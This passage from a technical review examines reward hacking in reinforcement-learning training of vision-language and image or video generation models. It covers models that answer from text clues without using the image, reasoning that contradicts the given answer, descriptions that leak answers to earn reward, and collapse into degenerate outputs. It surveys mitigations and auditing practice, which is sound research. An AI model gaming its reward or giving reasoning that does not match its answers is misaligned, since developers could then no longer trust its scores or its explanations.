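Ye and colleagues also found that changing the training questions can fix this without changing the reward. The new questions describe a point in a plot without naming it, such as the point with the smallest y-coordinate, and ask for its x-coordinate. The text contains no clue to the answer, so the model has to find the point in the plot.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward split equally between a correct answer and the right format. Its accuracy on plots with 20 points, more points than any training plot had, rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images instead gave almost no improvement after 30 steps. At the same stage, the model had gained 32.3 percentage points when trained without captions, but only 12.0 when the prompt included a caption from which it could work out the answer. Both models earned nearly the full reward, but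 the one trained with captions could earn it by reading the text.

Training only on coordinate plots, which are a narrow test, lowered the model's score on a general set of visual reasoning questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. With a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions, the model scored 51.9% and still achieved more than 80% of the gain in finding points after 30 steps. Adding some questions that can't be answered without the image seems a good first step for a developer with a simple correctness reward.

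### Rewarding use of the image directly

Another approach rewards the model's description of the image. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a description, some reasoning and an answer. The same model then answers the question again using only the description, which earns a reward if this second answer is correct. The method calculates the advantages for the two rewards separately, much as decoupled normalisation does.

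Compared with rewarding only the answer, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.2. The effect on shortcuts is less clear. Li and colleagues define the language shortcut rate as the share of questions that the model answers correctly although its description isn't enough to reach the answer. They report a drop from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. But a plain average of their seven benchmark results gives a drop from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller model and no change for the larger one.

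A model could also exploit the description reward by stating the answer in its description, since the second attempt would then succeed however little the description reveals about the image. The language shortcut rate wouldn't detect this, because a judge could also recover the answer from that description. Removing answers from descriptions before the second attempt would help, though this may be hard when the answer is a visible detail, such as a colour.

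Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, penalised an 8-billion-parameter video model for answers that didn't depend on the order of events. During training, the model answered each question with the original video and again with its frames shuffled. It lost λ points when it gave the same correct answer both times.

Without the penalty, the share of answers unaffected by shuffling rose from about 76% to 91%, mostly between steps 16 and 24. With the penalty, the share later settled at 67% for λ = 1 and 48% for λ = 2. Starting the penalty before the sudden rise worked much better than starting it afterwards. Accuracy was also lower with the penalty, at 61% for λ = 1 and 55% for λ = 2, compared with 82% without it.

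Xu suggests that the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the reward formula could also explain the loss. A correct, properly formatted answer earns 1 − λ if shuffling the frames doesn't change it, while a wrong answer in the same format earns 0.1, so at λ = 1 the wrong answer earns more. Some questions, such as what colour a car is, can have the same correct answer in any frame order. Setting λ below 0.9 would make correct answers earn more than wrong ones, and applying the penalty only to questions about the order of events would avoid penalising correct answers that shouldn't change.

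### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it used the image, because the reasoning can stop matching the answer during training. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on spatial and counting questions, with a reward for correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose, but the reasoning increasingly supported a different answer from the one the model gave.

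They also tested five published models, all fine-tuned from the same starting model, by adding a false caption or starting the model's reasoning with a false claim. Both substantially reduced accuracy. The models that best resisted false claims were also the most inconsistent, because they often continued the false reasoning but then gave the correct answer. The commercial models in the study, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more accurate in these tests and more consistent, so the problem is avoidable.

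Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a mixture of true and false hints to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, made the model better at resisting false captions, but its reasoning still became less consistent. The second, rewarding a correct answer only when the reasoning agreed with it, preserved consistency. When they combined the two, the model learned to follow the true hints instead of checking hints against the image, because following them was an easy way to be both correct and consistent. Their results sometimes varied more between random seeds than between training datasets.

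Checking whether a model's answer agrees with its reasoning helps find problems, but it doesn't fully measure whether the model used the image. A model can describe an object that isn't there and then give an answer that follows from the description. The judge must therefore also compare the reasoning with the image.

### How reliable is the judge?

Model judges may be least reliable at that comparison. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges image sequences from simple grid games and asked whether the player had succeeded. Each successful sequence had a matching version in which a small change made the player fail. GPT-4o separated 22% of the pairs when the frames appeared together in one image, and 72% when they appeared as separate images. Qwen3-235B accepted two thirds of the successful sequences but separated none of the pairs in either format. Judging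 from the percentages, there were probably fewer than 20 pairs per judge, and grid games are unlike safety questions, but it is a serious concern that layout alone had such a large effect.

Yao and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it received a reference answer and a risk label. However, other Qwen models produced the references and labels, and the trained models were also Qwen models, so these models may share errors. The judge's instructions for scoring quality also identified the baseline's response and the trained model's response, always in the same order. Hiding which model wrote each response and running each comparison in both orders would be a simple improvement.

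Some vision-language judges also prefer detailed answers even when the details conflict with the image. If Yao and colleagues' judge has this bias, it may have scored the trained models too low, since the length penalty encouraged short answers, and may have missed fabricated evidence in longer answers. These errors could partly cancel out, but measuring them would require human ratings of a sample.

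Human review also requires a clear definition of hacking. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), ten experts reviewed 500 outputs from each of four benchmarks. They counted an output as reward hacking if a majority agreed that its answer was correct but its reasoning contained clear errors, inconsistencies or shortcuts. This definition covers a lucky guess with invented reasoning but not an unnecessary refusal, which Yao and colleagues' study would count. The two studies' hacking rates therefore can't be compared directly.

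## Limiting optimisation and auditing a run

A reward is most trustworthy on outputs like those its designers tested. For video, Su and colleagues widened the range of outputs on which the reward could be trusted by retraining the reward model as the generator changed. Most developers instead keep the reward fixed and limit how far or how fast the policy can change. They also have to audit the run, because none of these limits distinguishes an improvement from an exploit.

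### The KL penalty in image training

During training, each denoising step of a flow model adds Gaussian noise to a predicted mean. The policy and the frozen reference model use the same amount of noise, so the KL divergence at that step is

KL = |μ − μ_ref|² / (2s²)

Here μ and μ_ref are the two models' predicted means and s² is the variance of the noise. The penalty is therefore a scaled squared distance between the two means.

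In the Flow-GRPO study, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without this penalty. The composition reward used an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The lettering reward compared the text in the image with the requested words, and the third was PickScore. They set β to 0.04 for the first two and 0.01 for PickScore, aiming to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. The table also gives two held-out measures, ImageReward and DeQA. DeQA is a model that rates distortion and damaged texture.

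| Reward | KL penalty | Score on its own task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Composition | No | 0.95 | **2.77** | 0.44 |
| Composition | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

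With the composition reward, the runs with and without a penalty both scored 0.95, but the run without one lost about a third of its DeQA score. A detector can often count four giraffes in a damaged picture as well as in a clean one, so many different policies can earn the same reward. The penalty favours those that stay close to the starting model.

In the PickScore run without a penalty, different random seeds produced nearly identical images in a single style, and the held-out measures did not detect this loss of variety. Liu and colleagues suggest that quality did not decline because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check it.

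Liu and colleagues also conclude that the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early, since the penalised runs eventually reached a similar reward with better images. Gao and colleagues found that the two were equivalent in text-only models. These results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal KL divergence, while Liu and colleagues compared image quality at equal reward. The rewards also differ, since Gao and colleagues' proxy was an imperfect copy of the whole gold score, whereas the composition reward leaves out image quality.

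The penalty slows learning and pulls the policy towards a starting model that may be mediocre. In the earlier flowchart example, with a β of 0.04, the reward made a correct file about 148 times as likely. If the reference model draws a particular picture once in a million attempts, the same increase would raise that to only about once in 7,000.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback on a counting task. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten, which the starting model got right 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on ten objects was 28% without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and 9% with β = 0.04. Accuracy on the training task also fell as β rose, from 77% to 56% and 41%. Slower learning may therefore explain much of the gap, and a longer run would close that part.

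The KL penalty also doesn't depend on whether a change makes the output worse. A small change, such as slightly stronger colours in every image, raises KL only a little even if people dislike it. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. He and colleagues give each image a suspicion score:

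U = w(proxy) − average of w(auxiliary scores)

Here w is the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats on a given score. The auxiliary scores are the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward, which aren't part of the reward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The algorithm initially applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores and adjusts that share during training.

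GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at most. This stops an outdated reference from constraining the policy.

The third change rewards variety. For each image with a positive advantage, the algorithm finds the most similar image in the group, using features from the vision model DINOv3, and multiplies the advantage by the distance between the two. For example, two images with advantages of +1 and distances of 0.30 and 0.05 get new advantages of 0.30 and 0.05. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. Because typical distances are well below 1, the printed formula shrinks all the positive advantages, especially those of near-duplicates, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the advantages of varied images.

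The GARDO experiments use Liu and colleagues' lettering and composition tasks, with 600 training steps for lettering and 2,000 for composition. HPSv3 is the preference model, and diversity is the average distance between images generated for the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Lettering | HPSv3 | Diversity | Composition | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
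| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | **10.17** | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety rule | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned each task about as fast as GRPO without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. But on composition, its HPSv3 score ended below the starting model's, while ordinary GRPO with a penalty ended above it. Liu and colleagues' penalised run eventually reached 0.95 on the same task, so GARDO's clearest benefit is speed.

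The held-out evidence is also weaker than it appears. He and colleagues report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but both are used to decide which images to penalise, and DINOv3 is used for both the variety rule and the diversity score. HPSv3, PickScore and a CLIP score are more independent. On composition, PickScore was slightly below the starting model's level and the CLIP score was above it.

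The method has two further weaknesses. The suspicion score can't reveal a fault that spreads to every image, because w compares images within a batch. The average win rate is also about one half whatever the quality of the batch, so the average suspicion score hardly changes except through ties. The rule that adjusts the penalised share uses this average, so it may not respond when the whole policy deteriorates.

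Replacing the reference model also removes the limit on total drift, since each new copy allows the policy to move further. When He and colleagues extended the lettering run from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 dropped from 9.75 to 9.51, and PickScore, ImageReward and diversity also fell. The decline is small, but a developer who relied on GARDO to make long training safe would miss it.

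GARDO doesn't always preserve diversity either. When He and colleagues combined it with DiffusionNFT, which trains on the forward process, diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57. This was still better than the other DiffusionNFT runs, and the HPSv3 score rose to 12.17.

### Making clipping work in flow models

Clipping should keep each update small, but in flow models it can fail to do so. If r is the probability ratio that it limits, here calculated for each denoising step, then averaging over the sampled steps gives

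average of log r = −KL(sampling policy ‖ updated policy)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is never above zero, and the ratios tend to fall below 1. For an image with a positive advantage, clipping takes effect only when r rises above the upper limit, which almost never happens if the downward shift is large compared with the random variation in r.

*GRPO-Guard*, a CVPR 2026 paper, found that clipping in Flow-GRPO never restrained positive updates at any denoising step but often restrained negative updates at the last step. The policy could therefore keep strengthening whatever earned a high reward. The paper's method corrects the distribution of the importance ratios. With this correction, roughly equal shares of the ratios rose above the upper limit and fell below the lower one throughout denoising.

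The supplement also reports that, early in denoising, a hacked image model produces a simple layout with only the requested subjects, such as a dog and a table, and no surroundings. Later, it fails to refine the details, so noise and artifacts remain in the finished image.

To check image quality, the researchers combined HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a "gold" score, adding PickScore when it wasn't the reward. They also asked people to compare 100 pairs of images from each of the composition and lettering tasks. People preferred the corrected method for image quality and overall. On lettering, the corrected method improved faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04, and it still had the higher gold score when both methods used that penalty.

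However, the runs differed in more than clipping. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the corrected runs also used a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0003. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the correction also changes the size of the gradients, but running the baseline at several learning rates would show how much of the benefit comes from smaller updates.

Even correct clipping doesn't limit the policy's total drift. It also has no effect if training uses each batch for only one update before sampling again. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains that the sampling and updated policies are then identical when the algorithm calculates the gradient. Their ratio is therefore exactly 1, which is always within the clipping limits. Developers can check whether clipping matters in their own run by logging how often it restricts positive and negative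 updates.

### Rewarding a whole set of images

A reward for single images gives the policy no reason to keep drawing different ones, so another approach scores a set of images together. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones through the features of an image-recognition network:

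FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The m terms are the average features of the two sets, the C terms are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. If a generator draws the same image every time, its covariance is zero, and the whole variance of the real images is added to its score. The argument that the best policy repeats one picture therefore doesn't apply to this reward.

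FID normally needs about 50,000 images, which is too many to generate for each reward. Li and colleagues instead keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones of the same classes, and recalculate the FID. The reward for all 50 new images is the negative FID. The team regenerates the full set every ten steps so it stays close to the current policy. Calculating the FID took 8% of the time for each step.

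After 450 training steps, FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance based on DINOv2 features, which training didn't use, fell from 230 to 165. A model trained on ImageReward reached an FID of 34.26 and produced repetitive images with strange rainbow patterns. Comparing the models by FID favours the one trained on it, but these visible flaws suggest that the difference is real.

Variety didn't improve on every measure. Coverage, a measure of how well generated images represent the real set, rose from 0.870 to 0.895, but recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726. Li and colleagues report no human ratings.

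A good FID also doesn't mean that a particular image matches its prompt, and a bad image can earn a high reward because the other 49 in its subset are good. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) reduces the second problem by calculating how much removing each image changes the FID, and adds this to rewards for single images. Both approaches need a representative set of real images. Li and colleagues tested theirs only on fixed ImageNet classes, and it's unclear how to build such a set for open-ended prompts.

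### Before training: score degenerate outputs

Developers can adapt the blank-canvas check for flowcharts to other tasks. Before training, they could score a stock refusal as an answer to questions about images, or a still image in place of a video.

*EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates first-person videos of tasks, such as washing hands, from a starting image and an instruction. The reward covers reaching the goal, preserving the surroundings, plausible cause and effect, and image quality. Shen and colleagues made a fake video that shows the same image of the completed task throughout.

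The fake scored 0.82 for resembling the target, 0.30 for preserving the original surroundings and 0.21 for cause and effect. Its composite reward was 0.44, while the median for generated videos was 0.68. The other terms were necessary because a reward based only on the final image would have made the fake look successful.

This test was a reliability check on a finished reward, but a developer can also run it on the starting model's videos before training. As with flowcharts, the comparison matters most on the hardest prompts. If real attempts at a difficult task average 0.35, a still video that scores 0.44 has a positive advantage.

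One fake also can't represent every shortcut. A video that repeats the first frame would probably score well for preserving the surroundings and badly for reaching the goal, the reverse of Shen and colleagues' fake. If either fake wins on an important group of prompts, the developer should change the reward before training. A gate on visible progress might help, provided the starting model sometimes passes it.

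### During training: plot the terms separately

The composite reward can rise while one of its terms falls, so developers should plot each unweighted term on its own axis. It also helps to plot each term's spread within groups, which shows which term currently has the most influence. A third useful plot is the KL divergence from the original model. If the algorithm replaces its reference model, as GARDO does, divergence from the latest reference won't show the total drift.

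The plots should include several held-out measures that would fail in different ways. For a poster generator, these might be a model that detects distortion, a judge that compares whole images with the prompt, and the average distance between images generated from the same prompt. Liu and colleagues measured quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts separate from their training tasks. Testing on such prompts matters because a model trained on simple object lists may get worse at landscapes or portraits.

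Numbers alone aren't enough to identify an exploit nobody expected, so at each saved checkpoint someone should look at the outputs with the highest composite reward and those with the highest score on each term. They also need to look at a random sample to see how common a fault is. GARDO's suspicion score can also help choose outputs for inspection, since it finds images that do very well on the reward and badly on other scores. In He and colleagues' examples, the images it selected had high task rewards and very low unseen scores.

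For tasks with one answer per prompt, Yao and colleagues' newly rewarded failure rate can help identify more outputs to inspect alongside the earlier answers to the same questions.

### Choosing between five checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a model to draw posters. The composite reward weights correct lettering at 0.4, a checklist of requested content at 0.3 and a preference score at 0.3. At each checkpoint, an independent judge compares the model's posters with the starting model's on 400 new prompts, counting ties as half a win. The numbers are invented.

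| Checkpoint | Lettering | Checklist | Preference | Composite | Held-out win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.678 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.738 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.780 | **0.64** | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.817 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.844 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

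The composite reward rises throughout, but the held-out win rate peaks at checkpoint 3, much as a gold score does on an overoptimisation curve, so the developer should keep that checkpoint. Checkpoint 4 still beats the starting model, so comparing it only with the starting model would wrongly suggest that training was still going well.

Each win rate comes from 400 comparisons and has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so checkpoints 2 and 3 could be equally good. The drop to 0.58 at checkpoint 4 could also be partly chance, but diversity fell at the same time and checkpoint 5 is far worse. If the choice between checkpoints 2 and 3 matters, the developer should compare their posters directly on more prompts.

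The preference score is the term to inspect because it added 0.072 to the composite between checkpoints 3 and 5, while lettering added 0.004 and the checklist subtracted 0.012. Lettering had nearly stopped improving, so its scores probably differed little within groups, and the preference score therefore probably determined which posters training reinforced.

Suppose the highest-scoring posters at checkpoint 5 nearly all have the same glowing orange background. The developer could build a detector for unrequested orange backgrounds and veto positive preference scores for the posters it flags. Training should resume from checkpoint 3, because the model at checkpoint 5 has already learned to produce these backgrounds. The veto may miss other repeated styles, so if diversity starts to fall again, the developer could reduce the preference weight or strengthen the KL penalty towards the original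 model.

It's best to make one change at a time and to run an unchanged copy from checkpoint 3 for comparison. Without that comparison, an improvement caused by a different random seed could be mistaken for an effect of the veto. If every version again loses quality after a few hundred steps, stopping at checkpoint 3 may be sensible.

The held-out test should also generate images in the same way as the released model. Li and colleagues trained with 50 denoising steps to save time but used 250 for the final evaluation. The best checkpoint depended on which number they used:

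| Training step | FID with 50 denoising steps | FID with 250 denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.78 | 8.86 |
| 50 | 8.34 | 6.56 |
| 100 | **7.57** | 7.12 |
| 250 | 7.73 | 6.81 |
| 400 | 7.79 | 6.23 |
| 450 | 7.93 | **5.77** |
| 500 | 8.24 | 6.04 |

A developer who tested with 50 steps would have kept the checkpoint from step 100, which scored 7.12 under the final settings instead of 5.77. The type of sampler also matters. Li and colleagues found that gains from training with added noise hardly carried over to the deterministic sampler, which developers usually prefer for its speed.

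### How a held-out measure loses its independence

A measure kept out of the reward can still influence the final model if a developer uses it to choose checkpoints, because the choice favours lucky errors as well as real quality. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of the five measured rates will overstate the true rate by about 2.9 points on average. With 20 checkpoints, the average overstatement rises to about 4.7 points. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts makes their errors more alike, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

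Collecting more prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge's bias. If a developer tries ten reward designs and keeps the one a particular judge scores highest, that judge has become part of the optimisation. If the judge favours vivid colours, the developer will tend to select a reward that produces them, even though the judge's score never enters the advantage formula.

Building the reward and the evaluation on the same network, as with PickScore and HPSv2, which both use CLIP, causes a related problem even without any selection. Suppose a proxy is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the held-out measure and an error of its own. If these three parts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, outputs that score 3 points higher on the proxy are on average 1 point higher on each part. They therefore score 2 points higher on the held-out measure,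 although their true quality is only 1 point higher. If the policy finds a way to increase the shared error alone, both scores rise with no improvement in quality.

Developers can reduce these problems by using one judge and set of prompts to monitor training and choose checkpoints, and reserving another judge and set of prompts for the final comparison. The final judge should come from a different model family and have been trained on different data. If the final result leads to another round of training, the next comparison needs new prompts and, ideally, a new judge.

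### After training: compare with the starting model

The final comparison should use the same prompts and generation settings for both models, hide which model made each output and reverse the order of the outputs in half of the pairs. When Shen and colleagues checked for reward hacking, they excluded image-quality measures that were part of the reward. On measures outside the reward, their refined model came closer to the real videos, and its motion error fell from 4.03 to 2.94. Some of these measures still overlap with the reward. SSIM, for example, compares each frame with the real video, as one of the excluded measures does.

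They also compared GPT-5.5, which scored the training videos, with two other judges. Its ranking of 300 videos was similar to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro (correlation 0.83) and Qwen3-VL (0.78). When they trained with Qwen3-VL as the judge instead, the model still improved. This makes it less likely that the gains depended on a quirk of GPT-5.5, although all three judges could miss the same flaws.

The human ratings are stronger evidence. Twenty people rated videos for 25 prompts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had made them. After reward training, ratings rose from 3.94 to 4.75 for goal completion, from 4.16 to 4.71 for object consistency and from 4.02 to 4.25 for motion. Finding rare failures would require more prompts. The training details describe a single collection of 12,000 videos from the model before refinement. If training never scored the refined model's own videos, new exploits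 had less chance to emerge than in a long GRPO run.

Another useful control is to train with the rewards shuffled between outputs. In Shen and colleagues' test, motion error was 3.92 before refinement, 2.83 with the correct rewards and 4.21 with shuffled ones. The improvement therefore depended on which videos the reward favoured, not just on extra training.

Small human studies can confirm only large effects. With 100 independent comparisons, a 60% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. A developer with a limited budget could use automatic judges on many prompts and ask people to rate a random sample and a separate sample where the judges disagree. Only the random sample can estimate how often people prefer the new model overall.

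Diversity needs its own test because people who see one image per prompt can't tell whether more images for that prompt would look the same. The developer should generate ten or more images for each of several prompts, using the same random seeds for both models. A feature distance or the Vendi Score can measure the change in diversity, but measures may disagree, as recall and coverage did for Li and colleagues. Side-by-side grids of the two models' images make a collapse like the one in Liu and colleagues' PickScore run easy to see.
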